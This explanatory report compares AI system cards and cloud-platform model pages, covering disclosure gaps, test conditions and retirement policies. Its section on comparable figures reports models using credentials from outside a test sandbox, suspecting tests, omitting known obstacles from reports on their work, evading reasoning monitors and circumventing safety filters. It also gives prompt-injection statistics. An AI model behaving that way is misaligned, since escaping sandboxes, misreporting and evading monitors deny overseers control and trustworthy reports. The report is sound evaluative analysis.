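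Anthropic relies more on expert judgement. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, it had people use the model for demanding research tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review in Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes the main results. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first task and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

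Those figures suggest that the model did a great deal of work, but they are based on people's guesses about what would have happened without it. The other results were much weaker. No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not cross its threshold for novel weapons.

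The reviewer agrees with this conclusion but objects that Anthropic did not specify what higher number would have changed it. This is a good objection, because the graders' estimate nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, and readers cannot tell how much further it would have to rise to change the conclusion. The reviewer fears that with small steps like these, Anthropic could fail to notice in advance the model that finally matters.

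In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic explained that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Judging by failures makes sense here because the threshold is whether a model can replace a leading specialist, and someone who can't recognise a new idea is not a leading specialist, however well they do on exams. Anthropic's judgement would be easier to check if every card listed the disqualifying failures and the evidence that would show a model had overcome each one.

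A numerical threshold makes a disagreement much easier for outsiders to follow, because they can compare figures and see exactly where the two sides differ. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic supported its conclusion about AI research partly by noting that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. Shortly before the review of Mythos 5.2, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* argues that Anthropic therefore could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the relevant threshold. METR's estimate does not refute Anthropic, because it concerned a different, internal model, though the reviewer considers that model reasonably close in capability.

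OpenAI, by contrast, placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released to reach that level. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for this. The two companies define their thresholds separately, so their decisions don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at AI research than Mythos 5.2.

Among the older documents, Samadi singles out Anthropic's card for Claude 4 because it explained what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The card distinguished results that would rule out a dangerous capability, results that would confirm it, and a zone in between. Anthropic could neither place Claude Opus 4 clearly above its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction nor rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o was much more condensed. It rated the model's overall risk "medium" because persuasion, the highest-scoring category,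 was medium, so the overall rating gives almost no information about weapons.

### Figures that look comparable

Two companies may report the same kind of figure from tests run under different conditions. OpenAI tested Astra's answers to harmful requests without its production filters, to see how the model itself behaves. It also built these tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with safeguards by default. But it tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional production safeguards, and in those tests the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. That result is not the refusal rate of the finished product, and it is not comparable with a rate from OpenAI's tests.

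The way a company counts attempts can change a result just as much. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's estimate for the same model, an attack success rate of 8.5%, sounds far worse, but it allows an attacker 15 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

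1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%.

The number of attempts explains part of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and settings. Someone deploying an agent that reads thousands of web pages needs the figure for repeated attempts.

Reports of real use are also hard to compare. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions Anthropic monitored. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reports in its overview that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't be converted into each other because Anthropic gives a rate for one model and OpenAI gives a ratio between two.

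A trend within one company's tests can be more informative, but it still needs to be interpreted with care. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model. Most scenarios could only be solved by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

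The suspicion may account for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. Opus 5.5 voiced such suspicions less often and still had a rate of only 3.3%. Anthropic also uses other evidence, including outside tests by UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design.

Reports of regressions are some of the most useful parts of these cards, because customers can act on them. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, so a company upgrading from GPT-6 Astra would do well to check the work its agents report as finished. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's statements that it adjusted the models' refusals because resistance to jailbreaks had slipped, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in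 long conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations.

### What the cards leave out

Anthropic covers training data in less than a page of the Opus 5 card. It writes that it used a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also names its web crawler, ClaudeBot, says that the crawler follows websites' instructions on what it may collect, and gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI covers training data in one sentence of the Astra card, saying that it trained the model on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

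Neither training section gives the main data sources, the size of the dataset, the share from each language or field, the model's parameter count, or the computing power used to train it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. The review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* found no meaningful difference between the training summary for version 5.2 and earlier ones, so the summary does not explain how Anthropic improved the model.

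OpenAI partly credits Astra's better alignment to changes in the composition of its pre-training data, the material a model learns from in the first and largest stage of training. But the card's data section does not describe those changes. If changing the data can make a model behave better, other developers and independent researchers have a strong interest in knowing what OpenAI changed.

Customers would also benefit from more detail about training. Anthropic warns that the quality of Opus 5's output varies by language, and includes multilingual tests later in the card. A firm whose language is missing from those tests could roughly estimate the quality from the amount of training text in that language, if Anthropic published it. Information about data sources would also help outsiders judge whether a benchmark had leaked into training, as happened with Opus 4.5. A compute figure would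 help them estimate how much of a model's improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods.

### Whether more detail would do harm

Developers have two serious reasons to keep quiet: rivals could copy them, and attackers could learn from them.

The competitive reason for withholding information is strongest for the training recipe, meaning the choice and order of training data and the training methods. Companies spend heavily to find out what works, and a competitor could use a detailed account at once. Anthropic and OpenAI already defend against distillation, in which someone trains another model on their models' outputs, so it would be strange for them to publish the recipe.

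But this reason does not explain everything the companies withhold. A rival could not learn how to build a model from a figure for its total computing power. The figure might reveal commercially important information about costs and efficiency, but a rounded one would reveal less and still be useful to the public. The same is true of a breakdown of training text by language. Developers of open-weight models can't keep the architecture and parameter count secret, because anyone who downloads the parameters can inspect them. However, TecAdmin lists all the November flagships, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, as closed, so the comparison with open-weight models is limited.

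Each company's disclosures also suggest what the others could publish. Anthropic names its crawler and gives a knowledge cutoff in its training section, while OpenAI does neither in the corresponding section of the Astra card. OpenAI publishes cutoff scores for biology tests, and Anthropic gives none for the hardest part of its assessment. Meta states the risk it found before adding safeguards. None of these disclosures has obviously harmed the company that made it, so the others would need a specific reason to withhold the same information. The comparison can't show whether the companies could publish the make-up of their training data, because no close rival among them does so.

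The worry about attackers is better founded, but it applies mostly to details such as a working jailbreak, a detailed attack scenario or an unpatched vulnerability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a tester can publish without them. SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests from its test on evading screening. It told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published these findings after the release, when the weakness had already been fixed, together with a technical report on its methods, results and limitations.

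Another reason for secrecy, which gets less attention, is that a test becomes less useful once its questions are public, because the next model may learn the answers during training. Bio-Probe works only because the academics' results are unpublished. OpenAI still disclosed how many results there were, where they came from and what the model was asked to do with them. A reasonable standard for other tests is to keep the questions private and publish the design, conditions and scores.

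Confidential inspection may be the best compromise for the training recipe. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, which is much more sensitive than a summary of training data. An outside reviewer could examine the data under similar terms and publish a judgement on issues such as contamination or language coverage.

### When the cards appear

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have generally published each model's card when they released the model. Anthropic says it does this for every release. OpenAI did it with GPT-6 Astra, and with GPT-6.2 on November 17.

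Publishing a card on launch day is much better than publishing it weeks later, but it gives customers and independent experts no time to read the card before the model goes on sale. Mowshowitz and Turner both posted about the GPT-6.2 card four days after its release. SecureBio got access on October 26, reported preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI therefore had the final report four days before launch, but the public could not read SecureBio's own account until December 2, fifteen days after launch.

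The first version of a card can also contain mistakes. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone who used those figures on launch day saw the results under the wrong product's name, which matters because the two products have different safeguards.

A staged launch makes it hard to say whether a card is on time. OpenAI published its card for the GPT-5.6 models during a limited preview. OpenAI said it was still testing the models and working towards broader availability, so most customers could read the card before they could use the models. TecAdmin gives November 10 as the release date of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that the model would go first to selected cybersecurity companies, then to other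 trusted partners, and then to everyone else. A card published at the last stage would be on time for the public but late for the first customers. It is probably fairest to measure from the day the first outside customer can use the model for real work.

Companies use some models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's recent cards include a section on how it controlled the model inside the company before launch, but outsiders can read it only after the launch. Anthropic ties its system cards to releases, so an internal model like the one in METR's estimate can speed up the company's research without having a card. Its periodic Risk Report can cover some of this internal use. A company that publishes only a card at launch gives the public no comparable document for that period.

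## How cloud platforms document their own and other companies' models

The large cloud platforms devote most of each catalogue page to operating details that the developer's card normally leaves out, such as the regions where customers can use the model, the identifier they put in their code and the date the platform will switch it off. They leave the rest largely to the developer, because a platform knows far less about how a model was trained and tested unless it trained the model itself or ran its own tests. Microsoft sometimes also publishes the findings of its own safety review of another company's model, even when they are bad.

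### Amazon Bedrock

AWS uses the same page template for Amazon's models and for other companies' models on Bedrock, its service for calling models over the cloud. The entries below come from AWS's *Claude Opus 4.5*, in a copy of August 8, 2026, and from an undated copy of AWS's *Amazon*, the part of the Bedrock guide that covers Amazon's own models:

| Entry | Claude Opus 4.5 | Amazon Nova 2 Lite |
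|---|---|---|
| Launch date | November 24, 2025 | December 2, 2025 |
| End-of-life date | "No sooner than 3/25/2026" | N/A |
| Context window, the most text the model can take in at once | 200,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Longest output | 64,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Knowledge cutoff | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Input | Text and images | Text, images and video |
| Output | Text | Text |
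| Programming interfaces | Invoke and Converse | Invoke and Converse |
| Service tiers | Standard and Reserved | Standard, Priority and Flex |
| Further information | Link to Anthropic's card | Link to Amazon's service card |

Further down the page, AWS marks which Bedrock tools work with the model, lists the identifiers for calling it and links to a separate page for prices. The Nova 2 Lite page also has sample code, with five steps for new users, from opening an account to sending a first question.

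AWS also shows where customers can use each model. A request can stay within one region, stay within a wider area such as the EU, or go anywhere in the world. For Opus 4.5, AWS offers customers in Tokyo only the worldwide option. A company that must process its data in Japan therefore can't use the model on Bedrock, and it couldn't learn this from Anthropic's test results.

The template has no entry for safety tests, known weaknesses or unsuitable uses. For these, a customer has to follow the link to Anthropic's card. AWS presents the card as a source on "model development and performance", so a buyer worried about risks could easily skip it. The link also goes to one fixed file, which can be out of date unless AWS updates the link each time the card is corrected.

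AWS reports no tests of its own on Opus 4.5. In its service terms of October 1, 2026, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, AWS classes outside models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content" with separate terms. In *Predefined models*, the documentation for a sample project, AWS tells users to assess third-party models themselves and makes no promises about them. That disclaimer covers only the sample project, but it is consistent with the Bedrock page, where AWS vouches for little beyond how the model works with AWS's own tools.

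AWS's model pages contain mistakes. The licence link on the Nova 2 Lite page goes to an address for third-party model terms, although Amazon built the model. The sample code calls the model within the Northern Virginia region, but the region table marks that option as unavailable there, so a newcomer who copies the code may need a different identifier. On its page for Claude Sonnet 5, AWS wrongly wrote that customers couldn't switch off adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. A customer who believed the page might have paid for reasoning that a simple task didn't need. AWS recorded the correction in its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, a log that customers can subscribe to.

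### When Amazon retires a model

The end-of-life entry may be the most important for a company that builds a product on a model. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets out the rules for models launched on Bedrock from September 7, 2026. A model is Active, Legacy or End-of-Life. While it is Active, its page normally gives a date before which AWS will not retire it and the length of the Legacy period, which is the notice customers will get. The Legacy period is six months for most models and 45 days for the others. When it begins, AWS notifies customers and adds the actual retirement date to the page.

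Once a model is marked Legacy, new customers can't adopt it, and nobody can start a new job to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity, so a company that uses the model for a monthly report could be cut off long before the six months are up. After the retirement date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. AWS does not automatically move customers to a newer model.

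A company that has to retest its product and get it approved again could struggle to do so in 45 days, so it should check the notice period before it starts building.

AWS warns that its dates may differ from the developer's and that only the dates on its own page apply on Bedrock. One exception is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. For this model, AWS follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including their exceptions for safety or compliance, and promises no minimum period of its own. Customers who use it on Bedrock therefore also have to consult OpenAI's documentation.

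AWS promises in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* to keep each older model on Bedrock for at least 12 months. Opus 4.5 launched in November 2025, so it should stay available until at least November 2026. But the page gave March 25, 2026 as the model's earliest retirement date, eight months sooner than the rule allows. In August the page still showed that date and the model was still Active, so the date was no use to customers planning for the model's retirement.

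### Amazon's service cards

Amazon also writes a much longer document, the AI Service Card, for its own models. When AWS announced the cards for its first Nova models in December 2024, it described them as "a single place" to find intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on getting good performance. They are more like the FactSheets that IBM researchers proposed in 2018 than like system cards, because they cover a finished service and are written for the people who will build on it.

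AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* covers the release that was current on December 2, 2025, as customers use it through Bedrock. AWS warns that parts of the card may not hold for versions that customers have adapted, or for the models on its public website. The card has four main parts:

- The overview describes the service and explains how to judge its output.
- The part on uses and limitations covers suitable tasks, languages, the knowledge cutoff and advice the model isn't designed to give, such as medical, legal or financial advice.
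- The part on design covers training, testing, safety, fairness, accuracy, robustness, privacy, security and intellectual property.
- The last part gives advice on deployment, including human oversight and retesting when AWS releases a new version.

AWS calls an output "effective" if a skilled human evaluator finds that it doesn't contradict the facts in the prompt, contains no toxic or unsafe language, includes all key product information and is coherent and organized. A customer then collects prompts typical of the intended use, has several people judge each output, and calculates

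overall effectiveness = effective outputs ÷ all test prompts.

AWS gives no overall effectiveness figure for Nova 2 Lite, because it thinks each customer has to define and measure effectiveness for its own use. For example, if 170 of 200 outputs pass a customer's test, effectiveness for that use is 85%.

The requirement about product information looks odd in a general definition because it comes from AWS's worked example, in which an online shop turns lists of product features into catalogue descriptions. AWS gives the model the details of a box of kitchen trash bags, gets back a short paragraph, and finds that the paragraph meets all four criteria. But AWS also wrote that the shop's readers want "unembellished" descriptions, and the paragraph calls the bags "a great option" for food waste. None of the four criteria covers sales talk, so the example supports AWS's advice that customers write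 their own definition.

The card also has some test results:

| Test | Prompts | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get harmful answers, for instance on self-harm or animal abuse | 6,400 | Over 98% |
| Toxic prompts, with the service's full guardrails | 8,500 | Over 95% |
| Attempts to get biased answers | 1,400 | 95.8% |

These figures are more than a customer gets from the Bedrock page, but they are hard to interpret. AWS keeps the prompts private and gives no figures for earlier or competing models. "Over 95%" of 8,500 could still mean about 400 unsafe responses, and AWS doesn't describe how bad the worst ones were.

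In its card for Nova 2 Lite, AWS writes that it sees "no indications" that the model gives people more access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats than web searches, scientific articles and paid experts do. It adds that specialized firms and academics attack its models to find weaknesses in this area, but it publishes no scores or thresholds in the card. A long investigation would probably be excessive for a low-cost model meant for simple automation and customer support, but it would be reasonable to include a short account of which tests led to the conclusion.

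AWS's documentation is most helpful where it tells customers what can go wrong. It says that Nova 2 Lite supports over 200 languages but that the guardrails are meant only for the 15 in which Amazon has optimized the model. Polish and Vietnamese are not among the 15, so a company serving customers in those languages needs to test safety itself. AWS also says that it hides the model's step-by-step reasoning but still bills for it, and advises customers who need to audit that reasoning to take this into account.

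AWS couldn't write such a document about Claude with the same authority, because it didn't train Claude. But much of the practical advice doesn't depend on how a model was made. For example, AWS could test whether Bedrock's guardrails work in Polish with Claude and with Nova, and publish the results on both models' pages.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft describes Foundry as a catalogue of over 1,900 models in its overview for the older, "classic" version of the portal. Microsoft reviews some of these models against its Responsible AI standards and then sells them itself under its own product terms, calling them "models sold directly by Azure", or Azure Direct models. Most of the catalogue comes from partners and community contributors, who typically validate the models themselves. Microsoft says the providers also set the licence terms and price for partner models sold through its marketplace.

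Microsoft groups models by how it sells them, so customers can't always tell a model's group from its developer. Claude is a partner model, xAI's Grok 4 is an Azure Direct model, and Meta and Mistral have models in both groups.

For Azure Direct models, Microsoft promises model documentation and transparency reports that cover risks, mitigations and limitations. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* states that all other models, including Anthropic's, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

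In an undated copy of its list of partner models, whose newest Claude entry is Mythos Preview, Microsoft introduces Claude as delivering "exceptional performance while maintaining high safety standards". Microsoft had not tested this itself, though a customer could easily think it had. The sentence is advertising, or at best a summary of what Anthropic reports. The entries below it are more factual. They give each Claude model's input and output types, context window, eight languages, tool support and response formats. Microsoft also links to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a model that only selected customers could use.

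Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations in either case, and sells a tool for doing so. The tool uses one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to try common attacks on the customer's application, and another to label the answers for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and similar problems. Microsoft compared the labels with human judgements, using 500 English texts and 500 image-related samples for each area of risk. They agreed well on sexual content and self-harm but less well on violence and hate. The tool works best in English, and its categories don't include risks such as expert help with a biological weapon or sabotage by the model, so customers still need the developer's card for those.

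Microsoft also calls its page on a model a model card. The page has quick facts at the top and separate tabs for details, benchmarks, existing deployments and the licence. On the benchmarks tab, customers can compare models that Microsoft has run on the same public tests. According to Microsoft's *Model benchmarks*, a model's accuracy score is the average of its scores on several datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that scores 0.9 on one dataset and 0.5 on another therefore gets the same average as a model that scores 0.7 on both, so a customer with a particular task learns more from the score on the most relevant dataset.

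For safety, Microsoft uses HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and reports the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks.

A lower rate is better. Charts plot this rate against quality so that customers can, as Microsoft suggests, pick the best-performing model within a chosen safety limit. This is an advantage over comparing developers' cards, whose test conditions differ. But Microsoft calls HarmBench a proxy for safety, and a low rate on it is little evidence that an agent won't delete the wrong files. Microsoft also notes that benchmark data isn't available for all models.

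### Microsoft's findings on Grok and DeepSeek

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had posted praise of Hitler on X. Microsoft was preparing to offer the model at the time. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) reports that the posts alarmed people inside the company, and that its staff spent July attacking the model to find weaknesses before a restricted preview.

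Microsoft then sold the model and published its findings on the catalogue page, *Grok 4*, last updated in September 2025. Microsoft reports that its evaluations found Grok 4 "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and offered through Azure Direct, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It warns that Grok 4 may be more inclined than other models to produce explicit content, and that Microsoft's content filter may not cover every kind of harm the model can cause. It asks customers to use the filter, add their own safety instructions and test the model before putting it into production.

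This is the most useful safety information in any of the catalogue pages discussed here. Microsoft earns money when customers use Grok, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. It could also compare Grok with other companies' models, which a developer has less reason to do fairly with its own model. The finding would be stronger with numbers in the text, but Microsoft refers readers to safety results in the benchmarks tab.

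Microsoft's announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, is less direct. It praises the model's "exceptional performance", reports that the model went through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks", and refers readers to the catalogue page for more about safety. Someone who read only the announcement would assume the tests had gone well. The announcement also gives a context window of 128,000 tokens, while the catalogue page gives 256,000.

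Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* and *DeepSeek V3.1* pages carry notices like Grok's, reporting similar findings from Microsoft and outside researchers. The V3.1 page explains that "less aligned" means the model seems to have had less of the refinement that makes behaviour safer and more appropriate. The Grok page should include that explanation too, since few buyers will know the term.

Microsoft's page for a later model, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, has a similar warning that Microsoft didn't update properly. In a copy of June 1, 2026, the warning refers to Grok 4.1 throughout. Microsoft writes that it runs Grok 4.1 with a safety prompt that customers can't switch off. Customers can't tell whether Microsoft also tested version 4.2, whether the result was the same, or whether the fixed prompt applies to that version.

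Other parts of the page have the same problem:

- Microsoft lists a weakness in complex reasoning compared with "the reasoning variant", although the page is about the reasoning variant.
- It gives context lengths of 256,000 and 262,000 tokens, and elsewhere warns about tasks beyond 2 million.
- It names six languages in one place and counts one in another.
- Eight entries, including the model's architecture and training cut-off date, contain only a note that the provider hasn't supplied the information. The summary of specifications nevertheless gives September 2025 under "Training Data".

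Microsoft's long template is useful here because its empty entries show customers what xAI has not disclosed, which they might never notice on a shorter page. However, the contradictions make it hard to trust the filled-in entries.

Microsoft also investigates the security of "key" models before hosting them and watches for later changes, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, which is written from Microsoft's point of view. In this context, Microsoft treats a model as software in a virtual machine and is concerned with whether it could attack the machine or Microsoft's network, so a model can pass the check and still give dangerous advice.

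Comparing pages can also mislead customers. Microsoft tested Grok and put a warning on its page. It did not test Claude, so the lack of a warning on Claude's page doesn't show that Claude would have done better, though it may well have. Microsoft could prevent this misunderstanding by stating on every partner model's page that it has not evaluated the model.

### Google Cloud

Google splits its description of another company's model between a documentation page and a card in Model Garden, its model catalogue. An undated copy of Google Cloud's overview page for Claude covers 17 models, up to Claude Opus 5.5. The page explains how customers pay and how to send requests, and describes each model in a sentence. To use a model, customers must go to its Model Garden card.

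The one-sentence descriptions give customers little help in choosing a model. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same description, "Built for coding, agents, and professional work at scale," so a customer can't learn from it why to upgrade. Google also still calls Opus 4 "state-of-the-art" and Opus 4.1 an "industry leader" on a page that lists six newer Opus models above them. These phrases were presumably accurate enough when the models came out, but they are undated, so a newcomer could take them for current comparisons.

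Google reports no safety tests of its own on the overview page. It recommends that customers keep a 30-day log of prompts and answers to track misuse by their users.

The Model Garden card is harder to use for anyone who manages many models. In *Vertex AI PublisherModel API does not expose Model Garden model card metadata*, Surendra_Galwa, a user of Google's developer forum, describes trying to build an automatic inventory. The website showed each model's display name, description and tags, but the API returned only technical fields such as supported actions and launch stage. Someone replied that they would ask the Model Garden team, but the thread has no later answer. The thread predates the service's renaming, so Google may have fixed the problem since. If it hasn't, a bank with dozens of models has to copy the descriptions by hand and check them again whenever Google rewrites them. AWS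 handles at least one such field better, because customers can retrieve a model's lifecycle state automatically.

Google publishes a catalogue entry and a model card on safety and limitations for its own Gemini models, but it can provide only the catalogue entry for Claude because it is not Claude's developer.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Whoever uploads a model also writes its model card, a text file with a block of structured data at the top. Hugging Face adopted model cards after people behind the original proposal had joined the company. Its standard template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but uploaders can leave them out.

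In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on January 11, 2026. They recorded whether each had a model card, an explicit licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. They also searched the cards for words linked to 12 kinds of risk from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency.

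Almost every model had a card (498 of 500), and 425 had an explicit licence. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 376 models, but an acceptable use policy for only 106. That last figure excludes Alibaba's 96 Qwen models (19.2% of the sample), because Alibaba publishes its usage policy elsewhere and doesn't mention it in the cards or licences. Including them would have raised the share with a policy from 21% to about 40%, so many of the policies counted as missing do exist, but the person who downloads the model isn't shown them.

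The keyword results overstate how much developers document security and weapons risks. Chae and colleagues report that 288 cards contain words about information security, and 256 contain words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But "capabilities" counts as a keyword in both categories, so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" would be counted in both. Because the counts only measure which words developers use, they can't establish how many developers tested for anything, and the true number for weapons is probably far below 256.

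The comparison between developers is more informative, although it has the same weakness. Meta and Google used many of the keywords, while Qwen used few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many keywords a card contained. If customers rewarded good documentation, or if success led developers to write more of it, the most popular models should have had fuller cards. Apparently each developer follows its own habits, and one company's habits shape dozens of cards, so the 500 cards reflect far fewer than 500 separate decisions.

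Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing the test, the failures or the conditions under which safety breaks down. They also complain that developers seldom disclose in a standard way when they have trained a model on another model's output. Without that disclosure, a downstream provider can't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from or what else it may have learned from the other model.

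Chae and colleagues propose a safety card on which developers would name the models that influenced their own, explain how, and record what happened under role-play, repeated pressure and jailbreak attempts, along with the size of the test set. Benchmark scores would be optional. They acknowledge that developers would still be reporting on themselves and could choose what to show, and suggest that platforms could require verification.

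Good cards matter more for open-weight models than for most others. People can modify and republish these models, and a model may keep its original card after someone has removed its safeguards. A cloud platform can correct its own page or stop selling a model, but the uploader of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or correct the cards that come with them.

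### Whether a short page is enough

The platforms have a good case for keeping catalogue pages short. Most visitors want an identifier, a price or a region, and would have to search a 200-page report for it. The developer knows the model best and corrects its own card, while a platform with 1,900 models would struggle to keep copies of every safety finding up to date. The Grok 4.2 page supports this argument, because Microsoft did not keep everything it wrote there consistent. Chae and colleagues also cite research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information.

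The customer's objection is that keeping a page short doesn't justify omitting serious weaknesses. Google describes two superseded models as outstanding, and Microsoft praises Claude's safety. A sentence about a serious weakness would take no more space. Customers also pay the platform, and a small company may have no direct contact with the developer. If it has to find every limitation in the developer's model card itself, it does much of the work of choosing a safe model, though it is less equipped to do so than the platform or the developer.

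Microsoft's overview explicitly makes customers responsible for reading the catalogue description, the provider's card and other relevant documents, for choosing a suitable model and for adding safeguards. This is partly fair, because only the customer knows what the product is for. A platform can't foresee that a hospital will use a cheap customer-service model to answer questions about drugs. But the platform can see problems that affect all its customers, and having thousands of them look for the same problem separately is wasteful.

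On balance, the platforms' model pages should include the information customers want but stay short, as the platforms prefer. A few more lines would be enough to state who has tested the model and when, the one or two weaknesses most likely to cause harm, and when the page was last changed, and to link to the current version of the developer's card. Microsoft's paragraph on Grok 4 shows that a platform can publish an unflattering finding about a supplier's model and still sell it. The main work would be keeping these lines current, which the platforms already do, with some lapses, for regions, prices and retirement dates.

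## Claude Opus 5 as described by Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, customers could also get it on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The table below compares Anthropic's system card with the three platforms' pages on the model. It uses two copies of the Bedrock page, one dated August 12 from AWS's main documentation site and one dated November 3 from its European site. The copy of Google's page is dated October 26, and the copy of Microsoft's is dated July 26. "Stated" means the company gives the information itself, and "linked" means it sends the reader to another document.

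| | Anthropic | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Stated: July 24, 2026 | Stated: July 24, 2026 | Stated: July 24, 2026 | Absent |
| Context window | Absent | Stated: 1 million tokens | Stated: 1 million tokens of input | Stated: 1 million tokens |
| Longest output | Absent | Stated: 128,000 tokens | Stated: 128,000 tokens | Stated: 128,000 tokens |
| Knowledge cutoff | Stated: May 2026 | Stated: May 2026 | Absent | Absent |
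| Retirement date | Absent | August: absent ("N/A"). November: stated, not before July 24, 2027 | Stated: not before January 24, 2027 | Absent |
| Intended uses | Linked: Usage Policy, on forbidden and high-risk uses | Stated: one sentence | Stated: six areas | Stated: a short description |
| Test results | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Known failures | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
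| Safeguards | Stated | Linked: Bedrock's own tools | Absent | Absent |
| Link to the system card | Is the card | Absent | Absent, but links to Google's own model card | Absent |

For the context window, output limit and retirement date, the Anthropic column refers to the part of the card that introduces the model.

The companies agree on these basic figures wherever they give them, but a customer needs more than one document to find them all. AWS lists the knowledge cutoff, while a Google customer has to look for it elsewhere. Without the cutoff, the customer can't tell that the model probably doesn't know about a tax rule from June 2026 unless the application supplies the text.

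The platforms also leave out results that would help them sell the model. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection in a web browser, with thinking switched on and no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5, compared with 31.5% on Opus 4.8. This would interest the platforms' customers, since all three offer Opus 5 for operating a computer. The platforms don't pass on the developer's test results, so customers get a description that contains only strengths. But since they omit favorable results too, they don't seem to be selectively hiding bad ones.

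Anthropic describes classifiers that screen requests for cyberattacks and a fallback that can hand a flagged request to Opus 4.8. It also lets security professionals apply for exemptions for legitimate work that would otherwise be blocked. AWS lists only its own safeguards, and in August their availability depended on the endpoint. Guardrails, Bedrock's filters for inputs and outputs, worked with Opus 5 on the bedrock-runtime endpoint but not on bedrock-mantle, the only one with an address for keeping requests within a single region. A customer who had to process data only in Ireland could do so, but without Guardrails as a built-in feature. AWS gave these facts in separate tables, so customers had to connect them themselves.

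One model can't show how often platforms omit such information. None of the three cloud platforms developed Opus 5, so the comparison doesn't cover models they built or tested themselves, and Microsoft did publish warnings about Grok and DeepSeek. The copies of the pages also date from different times. Microsoft's is from two days after the launch, and the company may have filled some of the gaps since. The example shows only what a customer could have learned from these pages on those dates.

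### The missing link to the system card

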